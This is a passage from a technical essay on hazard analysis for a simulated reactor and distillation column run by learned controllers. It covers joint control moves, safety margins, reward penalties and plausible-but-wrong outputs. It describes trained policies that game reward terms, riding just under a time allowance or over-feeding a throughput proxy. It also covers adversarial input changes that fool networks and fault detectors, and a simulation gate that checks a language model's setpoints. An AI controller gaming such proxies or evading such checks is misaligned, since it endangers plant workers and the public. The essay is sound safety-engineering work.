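With more variables, engineers collect the gains in a gain matrix, which has a row for each measured variable and a column for each manipulated one. The standard example is a high-purity distillation column, which Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988), in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*, describe with

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta y_D\\ \Delta x_B\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.878 & -0.864\\ 1.082 & -1.096\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\Delta L\\ \Delta V\end{pmatrix}.$$

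Here $L$ is the reflux and $V$ is the boilup, the vapour sent up from the bottom of the column. The outputs $y_D$ and $x_B$ are the fractions of the lighter component in the top and bottom products.

Raising the reflux by one unit and cutting the boilup by one unit changes the two compositions by 1.742 and 2.178. Raising both by one unit changes them by only 0.014 and −0.014. The opposed moves change how much product leaves at each end, which strongly affects purity, whereas the matched moves only change how much material circulates inside the column. Singular value decomposition finds the strongest and weakest directions of any gain matrix. The ratio of their gains is the condition number, here about 142, and a plant with a high condition number is called ill-conditioned.

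Moves in the weak direction can also be dangerous, though less obviously than moves in the strong direction. To raise the top composition by one unit without changing the bottom, a controller must add about 40 units of reflux and 39 of boilup. Their effects on the top almost cancel, at 35.1 − 34.1 = 1. If reflux rises by 20% more than requested and boilup by 20% less, errors that Skogestad and colleagues consider reasonable for process control, the net effect on the top becomes 42.1 − 27.3 = 14.8. In their simulation, feedback corrected the error before it got that far, but both compositions still reached about 6 on the way to their targets of 1 and 0. A HAZOP team reviewing either flow alone might well consider a 20% error minor.

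The remedy in that case was to have the controller set the flow of top product and the boilup instead. The same 20% errors then did little harm, although the condition number was still about 71. So a high condition number is a reason to investigate, but the team should also ask which errors are likely and in which direction they push the plant.

A learned controller can handle such a column, at least in simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) reports successful tracking on an ill-conditioned column, but its model was linearised around one steady state, so the strong and weak directions stayed fixed. Rosenthal (2026) simulated a nonlinear column in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* and found condition numbers from 150 to 6,800 as the feed's flow and composition varied. A network that learned the directions at one operating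 point could be badly wrong about them at another.

The same ideas give four entries for the invented reactor's list. They were derived here and don't come from a published source.

| Guide word | Joint deviation | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| As well as | Coolant falls as well as feed rising | Limit on the combined move |
| Part of | Feed rises, but the matching coolant increase never arrives | Hold the feed until the measured coolant flow rises |
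| Before | Extra feed takes effect before extra coolant | Move the coolant first |
| More | Feed and coolant both rise by 20% when the temperature needs to change by one degree | Limit on total movement |

### Counting the combinations for twelve variables

Two manipulated variables are easy to examine together, but the Tennessee Eastman plant has twelve. This plant is a simulation based on a real process, and researchers use it to compare controllers. If each variable can go up, go down or hold, the counts of possible joint moves are as follows.

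| Joint moves | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Two variables move | $\binom{12}{2}\times 2^2$ | 264 |
| Three variables move | $\binom{12}{3}\times 2^3$ | 1,760 |
| Every pattern except holding all twelve | $3^{12}-1$ | 531,440 |

The last figure includes the 24 moves of a single variable. Pumfrey's braking study used four hours per deviation as an upper bound. At that rate, the pairs alone would take 1,056 hours and the full set more than two million. The counts also leave out the size and timing of each move and the state of the plant.

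### Shortening the list

The team could group variables that share an inventory or an energy balance, as the reactor's feed and coolant do. If it could sort the twelve variables into three groups of four, it would have $3\times(3^4-1) = 240$ patterns to consider, including 72 pairs. But grouping can hide interactions between groups. *Features of Linear Models that May Compromise Model-Based, Plant-Wide Control Techniques* (Yapur, 2022) describes how the Tennessee Eastman plant returns unreacted material from its separation stage to its reactor. Moving a valve in one group can therefore disturb the other end of the plant later, so the team would have to add patterns that combine variables linked by the recycle.

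*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers. An algorithm groups actions at a more abstract level to keep the number of combinations manageable. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, the method found causes that a previous analysis had missed. A process team could use it where the network shares control with people, for instance when an operator cuts the coolant for maintenance while the network is raising the feed.

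For a limit on a single measured variable, the team can calculate the worst pattern directly. If variable $i$ has gain $g_i$ and can move by at most $m_i$, the largest rise is

$$\Delta T_{\max} = \sum_i |g_i|\,m_i,$$

which happens when every variable moves as far as it can in its harmful direction. For the reactor this gives 3.0 + 2.5 = 5.5 degrees. The Tennessee Eastman plant has 41 measured outputs, so a high and a low limit on each would require at most 82 patterns instead of 531,440. The singular value calculation answers a different question, because it finds the largest overall change across all outputs and its answer depends on the units.

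This shortcut relies on a linear model, which may be inaccurate. Yapur linearised the Tennessee Eastman plant with two standard software commands, and one model's total deviation from the full simulation was 26 times the other's. Both had such high condition numbers that Yapur judged neither reliable for calculations that invert the matrix. The worst-direction sum needs no inversion, but a gain with the wrong sign would still make it pick the wrong pattern. Yapur modelled the plant without its basic control loops, which leaves it unstable and usually makes it shut down within an hour. Gains measured from setpoint changes with those loops running would probably be more reliable. The team should still test the calculated worst pattern in a nonlinear simulator at several operating points.

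Pairwise testing, a technique from software testing, reduces the number of simulator runs needed. Every pair of settings for every pair of variables appears in at least one run. For twelve variables with three settings each, a standard design covers all 264 pairs of deviations in 27 runs. However, most of the variables move in each run, so one can mask the effect of two others. For example, more feed with less coolant might look harmless because the same run also used colder feed. The design also does not guarantee that every triple appears. The team should therefore also test pairs that look hazardous on physical grounds by themselves.

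It is also helpful to check which joint moves the network makes. An engineer can run it through recorded and simulated states, log its moves, and sort them by their predicted effect on temperature. If the network never raises feed while cutting coolant, that is reassuring for the tested states but only weak evidence about others.

A limit on the combined move protects the reactor even from patterns that nobody has listed. For example, the setpoint software could require

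$$0.6\,\Delta f - 0.5\,\Delta c \le 3$$

over each half-hour. The network could then raise the feed by 5% alone, or with extra coolant, but could not also cut the coolant. To get the same protection from separate limits, the team would have to tighten both from 5% to about 2.7%, which would slow down harmless moves too. The rough model gives a rise of 3.3 degrees at this limit instead of 3, which still leaves the reactor below its alarm.

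When a formula is too crude, software can simulate each proposal before it reaches the plant. In Rosenthal's study, a language model proposed two composition setpoints every five minutes. A checking program copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead with both setpoints, and tested the result against nine limits. It replaced any proposal that failed with the last one that had passed. At an operating point where the language model tended to drift away from its specification, the check cut the 95th percentile of accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77. But it let the early steps of the drift through, because each was harmless over 30 minutes. It also used an exact copy of the column, which is not possible for a real plant.

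### Doesn't model predictive control already do this?

Conventional controllers can pose this hazard too, because any controller shared by several variables makes correlated moves, trained or not. Model predictive controllers have moved many variables together for decades, in plants with ordinary HAZOPs. The controller that reacted so badly to flow errors in the distillation study was also conventional, built by inverting the gain matrix. Combined limits and an independent trip protect against both kinds of controller. Sites that installed model predictive control without asking about joint moves should probably do so now.

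The comparison does not hold for inspection. An engineer can read the gains of 0.6 and −0.5 from a model predictive controller's process model and check their signs against the physics. *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (2022) describes two main tools for examining such a model: singular value decomposition and the relative gain array, a table of how strongly control loops interfere with one another. The controller also predicts the result of its moves, so with a 90 °C limit in its optimisation, it would avoid a pair of moves predicted to end at 90.5 °C.

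The reactor's network makes no such prediction. An engineer can calculate how much the network would change the feed for each degree of temperature, but this does not show how the reactor would respond to more feed.

An explicit model can be wrong. Rosenthal found no single tuning of linear model predictive control that worked best both at the normal operating point and away from it. When the language model chose the setpoints, the controller had about a third of the error in reaching its targets from unusual starting points, but ten times the error in rejecting disturbances. A network trained on a good nonlinear simulator might handle a runaway reaction better than a linear model, but the team would have to test this.

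The gain matrix describes the plant, so it remains useful after the controller changes. If the network replaces a model predictive controller, the team can keep the old model and use software to apply it to every pair of setpoints and block any pair with a predicted temperature above 90 °C. Near a runaway, the linear prediction will be too low, so the blocking threshold should be below the alarm temperature.

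## When does running at a constraint become a deviation?

Constraint riding means holding a variable at or very near its limit for long periods. A controller can do this for months without breaking any limit on its moves. In the invented reactor, the controller earns more throughput reward at a steady 89 °C than at 85 °C, and 89 °C is within the written limit of 90 °C. Plant owners often want constraint riding, so the team has to decide how much to allow and for how long.

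### Why the best point is on a limit

The earlier limit of 88% feed on a warm day, with coolant at 25 °C and the coolant valve fully open, was for a reactor at 85 °C. At a reactor temperature $T$, the limit is

$$F = 110\% \times \frac{T - 25}{75}.$$

That is about 95% at 90 °C. Each extra degree allows about 1.5 points more feed, so if profit rises with feed, the best point has both the temperature and the valve at their limits. More generally, when profit and the limits are linear in the manipulated variables, a best point normally lies at a corner, where as many limits are active as there are manipulated variables. A curved profit function can instead peak inside the limits, for instance if by-products formed above 86 °C cost more than the extra feed earned.

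Model predictive control exploits this explicitly by including the limits in its optimisation, which Bloor and colleagues consider a major advantage over reinforcement learning. The solution also gives each active limit a multiplier, the profit gained by relaxing that limit by one unit. For the reactor, this is the value of 1.5 points of feed per degree, which an engineer can compare with the harm done by the extra degree. Running at 85 °C when 88 °C would be safe wastes more than four points of feed in this weather. If the team called every approach to a limit a deviation, its list would fill up with normal production.

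### What gets worse near a limit

Running closer to the constraint leaves the network less time to respond. If the temperature starts climbing by one degree a minute, the network can send about five pairs of setpoints before the alarm when it starts from 85 °C, but only one from 89 °C. The reactor is also more sensitive when hot. In the earlier rough model of the accelerating reaction, losing 1% of the coolant flow raises the temperature by 0.5 °C at 85 °C and by about 0.7 °C at 90 °C.

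Running at a constraint can also leave the network with no valve travel to correct a disturbance. If the coolant warms by one degree while the valve is 80% open, the network can open the valve further, but if the valve is already fully open, the reactor warms by a degree too unless the network cuts the feed. If the reactor is already at its 90 °C limit, even a small disturbance takes it past the limit until the cut takes effect.

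Equipment can also wear out faster while every measurement stays in range. At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the sulphur in the blended crude oil rose by nearly 85% between 1984 and 2012 but stayed within the design basis, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013). Between 1992 and 2002, the temperature of one stream leaving the crude column rose from 329 to 360 °C. Sulphur corrodes hot steel, and both changes speed up the corrosion. One section of pipe lost about a third of its wall thickness in its first 26 years and another 57% of the original thickness in the next ten, more than four times as fast. It burst in August 2012. About 15,000 people sought medical treatment in the following weeks, according to the Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015).

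The accident did not involve a learned controller, and the pipe's low-silicon steel made it unusually vulnerable. But the economic incentive was similar, since refiners buy difficult crudes to save money. The refinery's hazard review had considered "leak/rupture" for that line but did not list corrosion as a cause.

A limit can also be in the wrong place. Hydrogen can crack hot carbon steel, and refineries use the Nelson curve to judge how hot the steel can safely run in contact with it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Tesoro Listening Session* (2014) counts at least eight refinery incidents in which this damage occurred below the curve. TWI's *High Temperature Hydrogen Attack (HTHA)* notes that guidance from 2016 set a margin of 50 °F (28 °C) for new equipment but none for existing equipment operating near the curve. A plant can tolerate an error of a few degrees in such a limit only if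 it runs well inside it.

### Calculating the back-off

The usual protection is a back-off, the margin between the average operating point and the limit. If the temperature varies normally with standard deviation $\sigma$, a back-off of $b$ leaves it above the limit for a fraction

$$p = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the time, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table takes $\sigma$ as 1.5 °C and the limit as the 90 °C alarm.

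| Average temperature | Back-off | Time above 90 °C | Per day | Feed, coolant at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 15.9% | 3.8 hours | 93.1% |
| 87.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 2.3% | 33 minutes | 90.9% |
| 85.5 °C | 4.5 °C | 0.13% | 2 minutes | 88.7% |

Each step down the table reduces feed by 2.2 points. The first step cuts the time above the alarm by more than three hours a day, and the second cuts it by about half an hour.

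Time above the 95 °C trip is even more sensitive to the average temperature. The same formula gives about one minute in 40 years at an average of 87 °C, and about four minutes a year at 88.5 °C. The team shouldn't rely on figures this far into the tail, because a stuck valve does not follow the distribution of everyday variation. But the figures do show how much protection a small move towards the limit can remove.

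A controller that reduces the variation can run closer to the limit at the same risk. If the network halved $\sigma$ to 0.75 °C, the reactor could average 88.5 °C and be above the alarm only 2.3% of the time. This is a good argument for constraint riding, if someone measures the variation at the new operating point. In the rough model, disturbances that give a standard deviation of 1.5 °C at 85 °C would give about 1.8 °C at 88.5 °C. The reactor would then be above the alarm 21% of the time, instead of the 16% expected if the standard deviation stayed at 1.5 °C. A sensor that reads low, or random moves that a controller makes to learn, would also reduce the margin.

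### How training sets the margin

In a conventional controller, an engineer can enter the back-off as a number. A trained network's margin depends on what its training rewarded, so the team has to run the network to find out how large the margin is.

**Penalties.** The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the reward. In the form given by *FAITH* (2026), a study of learned control outside the process industries, the penalty is proportional to the size of the violation. For the reactor, with feed in per cent, this would be

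$$r = F - \beta \max(0,\,T - 90).$$

Suppose the policy can shift the average temperature but not the variation around it. Raising the average by one degree earns about 1.47 points of feed. It costs $\beta$ multiplied by the share of time above 90 °C, because only those minutes incur a larger penalty. The policy does best where the two are equal:

$$P(T > 90) = \frac{1.47}{\beta}.$$

A penalty of 10 per degree therefore leaves the reactor above the alarm about 15% of the time, and a penalty of 100 reduces this to 1.5%. Reducing it to 0.13% requires a penalty of about 1,100. If $\beta$ is below 1.47, the extra feed outweighs the penalty at any temperature, so this reward gives no incentive to stay below the limit.

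Very large penalties can also cause problems. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the penalty weight on simulated robotics tasks. At a tenth of the original weight, a cart balancing a pole broke its limits in 26% and 56% of episodes. At ten times the weight, the cart was safe and lost no reward, but simulated quadrotor drones lost between 44% and 61% of their reward.

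A network also has to incur a penalty during training before it can learn from it. Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, simulated a reactor in which a side reaction runs away above 480 K. Crossing that temperature ended the run and added 100,000 to a cost that was otherwise below 3,000. Two networks were trained with a standard algorithm for 50 runs each. One crossed the limit once and the other nine times, and the one with nine violations finished with the lower average cost, 604 against 664. A third network, which started out reproducing a linear model predictive controller, never crossed the limit and averaged 92. None of the three incurred the penalty in ten tests after training, so the penalty may have worked by then. But three networks and ten tests are a small sample, and nine runaways during training would be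 unacceptable on a real plant.

Brandner and Lucia found more persistent violations on a simulated polymerisation reactor, despite a high penalty for them in training. They trained 288 networks to control the reactor directly, and only 58 completed all 50 test batches. Two of those broke the limits in fewer than 5% of the recorded states, the better one in 1.54%. Networks that only chose the settings of an expert-written recipe and its conventional controllers had no violations in the tests, and their batches were over an hour faster than with a hand-tuned recipe. These networks were also penalised for violations in training, so the improvement probably came from restricting what they could set.

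**Expected cost.** A designer can instead put a ceiling on the average cost of violations. Training adjusts the penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, to try to keep the average under the ceiling. As Bloor and colleagues point out, this still allows individual violations. An allowance of 1% of the year above 90 °C could mean 14 minutes every day or three and a half days in a row in August. The average is the same, but the long spell is much worse for anything that deteriorates with sustained heat. Training may also fail to keep the average under the ceiling. With a 1% ceiling, the cart-and-pole controllers in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* broke their limits in 4% and 10% of episodes.

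**Chance constraints** fix the probability of staying within the limits. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues applied one to a simulated bioreactor that produces a blue pigment. The network sets the light and the nitrate feed, and the limits apply to the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass.

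Petsagkourakis and colleagues first trained the network with no back-off and simulated many runs to see how far each constrained quantity strayed from its average. They tightened the limits by a multiple of that spread, retrained, and adjusted the multiple until enough runs met the original limits. They did this once with a known model whose parameters were uncertain and once with a model learned from only eight runs.

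| Model | Target | Runs within limits, no back-off | Runs within limits, with back-off | Final product, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 and 0.163 |
| Learned from eight runs | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 and 0.153 |

The back-off reduced the amount of product by about 2% in the first case and 11% in the second. Without it, networks trained with a penalty for breaking the limits still broke one in about half or more of their runs. This is strong evidence for calculating the margin explicitly, though a real plant would break its limits more often if it varied more than the simulator.

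Here a batch run counts as a success only if every limit holds from start to finish. A continuous reactor has no batches, so the team would have to choose a period over which the limits must hold, such as a day or a month. Meeting several limits together also requires more margin than meeting one with the same probability. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) splits the joint requirement into a separate requirement for each limit. If a reactor has two limits and each holds with 99% probability, the probability that both hold may be as low as 98%.

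**Hard filters** override unsafe actions, as in the formation-flying study by Hobbs and colleagues. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compared this kind of override with an adjustable penalty on simulated pendulum, cart and quadrotor tasks. With the penalty, violations reached 35.4% on the quadrotor even in the best version saved during training, while the override allowed none by construction.

In one quadrotor task from *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, the filter enforced every limit written into it, but 12.6% of steps broke some other limit. Adding two more limits to the filter reduced that share to 8.1%.

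The filter's model also has to be right. Suppose the filter allows as much feed as a clean jacket can support at 90 °C, which is about 95% with coolant at 25 °C. If deposits have reduced the jacket's heat transfer by 5%, the same feed takes the reactor to at least 93.4 °C. This error would seldom affect a controller that usually runs at 80% feed, but one that runs at the filter's limit would overheat the reactor on every warm day.

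### Limits with a time element

Refineries already have limits that take account of time. An integrity operating window sets limits on a process variable that can affect the condition of equipment. According to the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 584 (API, 2021), harm arises when operation deviates from the limits "for a predetermined period of time".

*Prevent Corrosion and Ensure Reliability* (AIChE, 2020) describes the practice's three types of limit. Exceeding a critical limit can cause rapid damage, so plants often put an alarm on it. Exceeding a standard limit, such as one on the sulphur content of crude oil, causes damage over a longer period, which usually leaves time to plan a response. Information limits apply to variables that staff track over time but cannot readily control.

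The reactor team could treat 90 °C as a critical limit and set a standard limit at 89 °C with a daily time allowance. It could also track the valve opening needed at 80% load as an information variable. If that opening rises gradually from 60% to 75% over a summer with no change in coolant temperature or supply pressure, deposits are probably building up on the jacket, even though the reactor temperature has not changed.

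The windows also keep a plant within the operating conditions that its risk-based inspection plan assumes, according to AIChE. If the old controller averaged 85 °C and the network averages 88 °C, the plan may no longer be valid, even though nobody has changed a limit. The team should treat the new average as a process change and tell the inspectors about it. AIChE recommends reviewing all the windows at least quarterly to find variables that are approaching their limits. A new network could change the reactor temperature by three degrees in an afternoon, so the first review should come within days of switching it on.

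Recommended Practice 584 is meant to prevent unexpected equipment damage, and it does not provide a complete list of operating windows. A review team has to add limits for the other effects of running at a constraint, such as less time to respond and less remaining valve travel.

### Deviations stated in time

The HAZOP deviation "more temperature" does not capture constraint riding, because a reactor can run at 89 °C for a month without its temperature ever going out of range. The STPA prompt "applied too long" comes closer, but the team still has to decide how long is too long. The entries below are for the invented reactor, and their thresholds are illustrative.

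| Attribute | Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Time near a limit | More | Reactor above 89 °C for more than four hours in a day |
| Frequency of approach | More | Temperature rises past 89 °C more than 20 times in a day |
| Number of active limits | More | Reactor above 88 °C with the coolant valve over 95% open, for 30 minutes |
| Remaining valve travel | Less | Coolant valve over 95% open for two hours |
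| Corrections by the filter | More | Filter changes more than 5% of feed setpoints in a day |
| Return from a limit | Late | Reactor still above 88 °C two hours after a spell of warm coolant has ended |

The back-off calculation can supply some of the thresholds. If the team intends an average of 87 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the reactor should spend about 2.2 hours a day above 89 °C. If the average drifts up to 88.5 °C, that rises to 8.9 hours. A threshold of four hours distinguishes the two cases fairly well, though slow disturbances will make the daily total vary. Other thresholds need different evidence. For valve travel, an engineer could work out how much extra cooling the largest credible disturbance would require.

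A separate program should keep these counts. A network that receives only current measurements has the same inputs after ten minutes at 89 °C as after ten days, so it cannot respond differently. A developer could add the accumulated time to its inputs and penalise anything over four hours. But training might then produce a policy that spends three hours and fifty minutes above 89 °C every day, because the time allowance would be another constraint to run at and would need its own back-off.

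## How can an output look plausible and still be wrong?

Suppose the network in the invented reactor outputs 80% feed and 73% coolant flow. Both values are well inside their limits, neither has changed much in the last hour, and an experienced operator might have chosen the same pair. At these settings, the jacket removes heat as fast as the reactor produces it when the reactor is 75 °C warmer than the coolant. The reactor therefore stays at 85 °C if the coolant is at 10 °C. But if the coolant is at 20 °C, the reactor heads for 95 °C, where the safety system shuts it down.

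An output can stay within its range and rate limits and resemble what an operator might choose, yet be wrong for the actual state of the plant. A network that is working properly would normally correct the error by adding coolant as the reactor warmed. The deviation becomes dangerous when the cause of the wrong output also prevents this correction, or when the correction comes too late.

### Who could detect the error?

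Pumfrey's original guide words for wrong values separated coarse errors, which the recipient of the data can detect, from subtle ones, which it can't. In the reactor, the feed flow controller can reject a feed setpoint of 140%, but it can't detect that 80% is too high because it has no information about the coolant. A checking program that also reads the coolant temperature could detect this. The same error can therefore be subtle for one recipient and coarse for another, and a team can sometimes make an error detectable by giving a checker one more measurement.

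Pumfrey recommends asking first whether anything could detect the error, and then whether the mechanisms in the design do. A team that stops after the first question may assume the plant has a safeguard that nobody has installed.

Some failed components keep producing what Pumfrey calls "believable information". If the call button on one floor of a building fails, the lift controller cannot detect the failure, because receiving no calls from that floor is normal. The more complex cases are sensors that drift and control systems whose internal model gradually stops matching reality. A network trained on last year's plant data is vulnerable to both problems.

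For the reactor, the cheapest test of whether the readings are believable is a heat balance. The earlier cooling calculation gives the heat that the jacket removes, expressed as the load that would produce it:

$$H = 110\% \times f \times \frac{T - T_c}{75},$$

where $f$ is the coolant flow as a fraction of its maximum, $T$ the reactor temperature and $T_c$ the coolant temperature. In steady operation $H$ should equal the feed.

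The table lists six ways the reactor's network could send a plausible but wrong output. The entries and the numbers that follow were derived for the invented plant.

| Cause | Deviation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature sensor drifts low | Less coolant than the heat load requires | Heat balance; second sensor |
| Coolant temperature stops updating | Less coolant than the heat load requires | Age of the reading |
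| Someone falsifies measurements | Any of the others | Separately wired sensor |
| A learned correlation breaks | Less coolant than the heat load requires | Simple controller or simulator |
| The reward measures the wrong thing | More feed than the reactor converts | Balance on the reactant |
| The network responds as if in another regime | More feed while unreacted material builds up | Heat balance |

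Four of the causes can produce the same deviation. An ordinary HAZOP would already list that deviation, but a team might miss the causes, each of which needs a different check.

### When the readings are wrong

A drifting sensor is hard to notice because the network keeps the displayed temperature where it should be. If the reactor's sensor drifts down by 0.1 °C a day, the network gradually reduces the coolant flow, and after 50 days the display still reads 85 °C but the reactor is at 90 °C. With 80% feed and coolant at 20 °C, the coolant flow will have fallen from 84% to 78%. A heat balance calculated from the displayed temperature accounts for only 74% load, and the six-point gap between that and the 80% feed reveals the drift.

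Deposits on the jacket can hide that gap, because they make the network open the coolant valve further, which raises the calculated heat removal. If deposits had reduced the jacket's heat transfer by 7%, they would almost exactly cancel the effect of the five-degree drift, and the balance would close at 80% with the reactor at 90 °C. Some deposits are quite likely to form over 50 days.

A second thermometer would reveal the drift, unless a technician had calibrated both against the same faulty reference. When two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong. With three, software can take the middle value and ignore one bad reading. Pumfrey considers such voting generally the only way for a component to stop a deviation completely, because a check that only detects and flags a fault still leaves the system short of its intended behaviour.

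When a signal goes missing, a function may use a stale input and produce a wrong number. In an example from Pumfrey, one function fails to deliver new data, and the next reads the old value from a store. Its output is correct for that value but wrong for the real world. In the reactor, the coolant temperature reading might stop updating at 15 °C an hour before the coolant reaches 20 °C. The network would still set coolant flow to 78%, which suits 15 °C, and the reactor temperature would rise toward 90 °C.

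Software can reject any reading older than a few minutes, but a communications gateway may put the current time on an old value. Software can also look for values that never change. That works for a noisy flow signal but not so well for coolant temperature, which might stay at 15 °C for hours on a mild night. Laboratory results are also hard to check because they are hours old even when everything works.

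Someone who falsifies measurements can imitate either fault, and can alter several readings together so that the heat balance still closes. The team then needs a measurement that reaches the checker by another route, such as a separately wired temperature sensor. In some newer plant designs, the safety system communicates with basic control, so an intruder might reach both. Koelemij would keep protection functions outside the AI's authority, so that it cannot change trip settings or suppress a shutdown, whatever inputs it receives.

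Some experimental evidence supports adding measurements. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) used a neural network to detect attacks in water-treatment data. A falsified input meant to make the water level fall too low escaped detection. After the researchers added one more measurement to the detector, the input that escaped it no longer had the intended physical effect. They tested only attacks already in the data set, so a more inventive attacker might still have succeeded.

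Software that replaces odd readings to keep the plant steady can also remove evidence of an attack. *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* reports that masking faults in Tennessee Eastman data significantly reduced recall, the share of attacks the detector found. The reactor's software should therefore log each raw reading before any substitution and run its plausibility checks on the raw value.

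### When the readings are right

A network can also produce a wrong output from accurate measurements. The National Academies describe an image classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Similarly, if warm feed in a reactor's training records always came from a tank that held a weak solution, the network may have learned that warm feed needs less coolant. It would then still cut the coolant when staff filled that tank with full-strength material.

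Comparing the network with a simple controller would help here. For 80% feed and coolant at 20 °C, the heat balance gives a coolant flow of 84%. If the network sets 76%, the reactor settles near 92 °C, which is above its alarm. But the team has to allow some disagreement, because a network that always agreed with the simple rule would not be worth installing. A tolerance of ten points would let this eight-point error through. A good simulator would justify a narrower tolerance, but only if its inputs included the strength of the feed.

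Plants often use a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity nobody measures continuously from other instrument readings. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) warns that a validated soft sensor can drift from the real process after maintenance, a change of feedstock or a switch of control policy. Collecting new samples, analysing them in the laboratory and retraining the model may take hours or days, and the biased estimate can affect control and alarms in the meantime. Installing a learned controller is itself a switch of control policy, so the team should recheck any soft sensor fitted while the old controller was running.

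One defence is to build conventional feedback into the policy. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found that a policy with a PID layer handled unobserved disturbances better than a plain learned policy in simulations of a stirred-tank reactor. A PID controller reacts to the temperature error whatever caused it, so it would help with the unexpectedly strong feed but not with a thermometer that reads low.

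A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what the plant's owners want. If the invented reactor's reward counts feed as throughput, the network can increase its reward by feeding material faster than the reactor converts it. Suppose the feed runs at 95% of full load but the reactor converts only 90% of full load. An overall mass balance will still close, because unreacted feed weighs as much as the product it would have become. The team needs a balance on the reactant, which requires analyzing what leaves the reactor. If the laboratory takes one sample every eight hours and no unreacted material leaves with the product, the vessel could accumulate 24 minutes' worth of full-load feed between samples.

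An output can be wrong but look plausible because it would be right in a different operating regime. Raising the feed to a reactor at 80 °C is sensible if the reactor is at that temperature because the feed is low, but if the reaction has stalled, it adds to the unreacted material in the vessel. The two cases can't be distinguished by temperature alone, but they can be by the heat balance. In the stalled reactor, the feed might be at 80% while the jacket removes only as much heat as a 60% feed should produce.

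A thermometer that reads low produces a gap in the same direction as a stalled reaction. A reactor that is hotter than it appears needs more coolant, but more coolant would slow a stalled reaction further, so cutting the feed is the safer first response to both. The balance also assumes steady operation, so it shows a false gap for some minutes after every change of load. If engineers set the software to ignore short gaps, it will also ignore the first minutes of a stall.

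### Small input changes with large effects

The network may also respond far too strongly to a small error in its inputs. Researchers find such errors by searching for the change that does the most damage. Most of their experiments on industrial equipment have tested models and fault detectors, not controllers.

*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) tested a network that estimates how much fuel an injector delivers. The figures below are mean relative errors.

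| Training method | Normal inputs | Random noise | Worst small change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% |
| With noisy examples | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% |
| Robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% |

In one example, a change well within reasonable sensor noise raised the standard network's error from 4% to 15%. A test with random noise would have made that network look fairly safe. Robust training removed most of the weakness but raised the normal error by more than half.

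Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, obtained a similar result for a simulated heat exchanger. Four types of network predicted pressure and velocity throughout the exchanger from 102 inputs, with errors of about 1.5% or less on ordinary test data. Changing one input within its physical limits could push the error past 10% in at least 87% of test cases for every type, and past 30% in 9% to 25% of cases. Random changes of the same size almost never did this.

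All the successful single-input changes also passed a standard outlier check, which flags values too many standard deviations from the average. The abstract gives errors of 37 to 63% from changes to fewer than 1% of the inputs. That is a little misleading, because no single change in the detailed results raised the error above 40%, so the largest errors must have needed several changes.

Fault detectors are also vulnerable to attack, so they can't be trusted without question to check the controller. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) tested six kinds of attack and five defences on three fault-diagnosis networks, using Tennessee Eastman data, and reports that the networks were strongly vulnerable. For learned controllers, *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*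 (2024) found that attacks had significant effects in a simulated energy system and that small changes to the observations were difficult to detect.

These results matter most for sabotage, since ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to produce the worst change. But the underlying weakness is an excessive response, which a review team can ask about directly. At 80% load with coolant at 20 °C, the heat balance requires about 1.3 points more coolant flow when the coolant warms by one degree. If the network moves the flow by ten points for the same warming, an engineer should find out why. The engineer also has to search for the worst combination of small errors, because adding random noise would probably miss it.

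### A safety gate that simulates each proposal

Rosenthal's July 2026 distillation study, described earlier, counted how many of the language model's purity targets failed the 30-minute simulation used as a safety gate. The gate's nine constraints covered the purity of both products, the liquid held at the top and bottom of the column, whether flows and compositions were physically feasible, and actuator limits.

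The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because of the upper limit on the purity of the top product. That limit was 0.99, the same as the target, and normal control sometimes settled a few ten-thousandths above it, which the gate counted as a violation. Most of the blocks therefore had little to do with bad judgement by the language model. In 221 cases, the gate blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same target. At one operating point with low feed, it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, and every run ended there because there was no earlier accepted target to fall back on.

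The gate also corrected 318 off-target proposals by replacing them with the specified purities. After a 20% drop in feed at the normal operating point, the median accumulated error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it.

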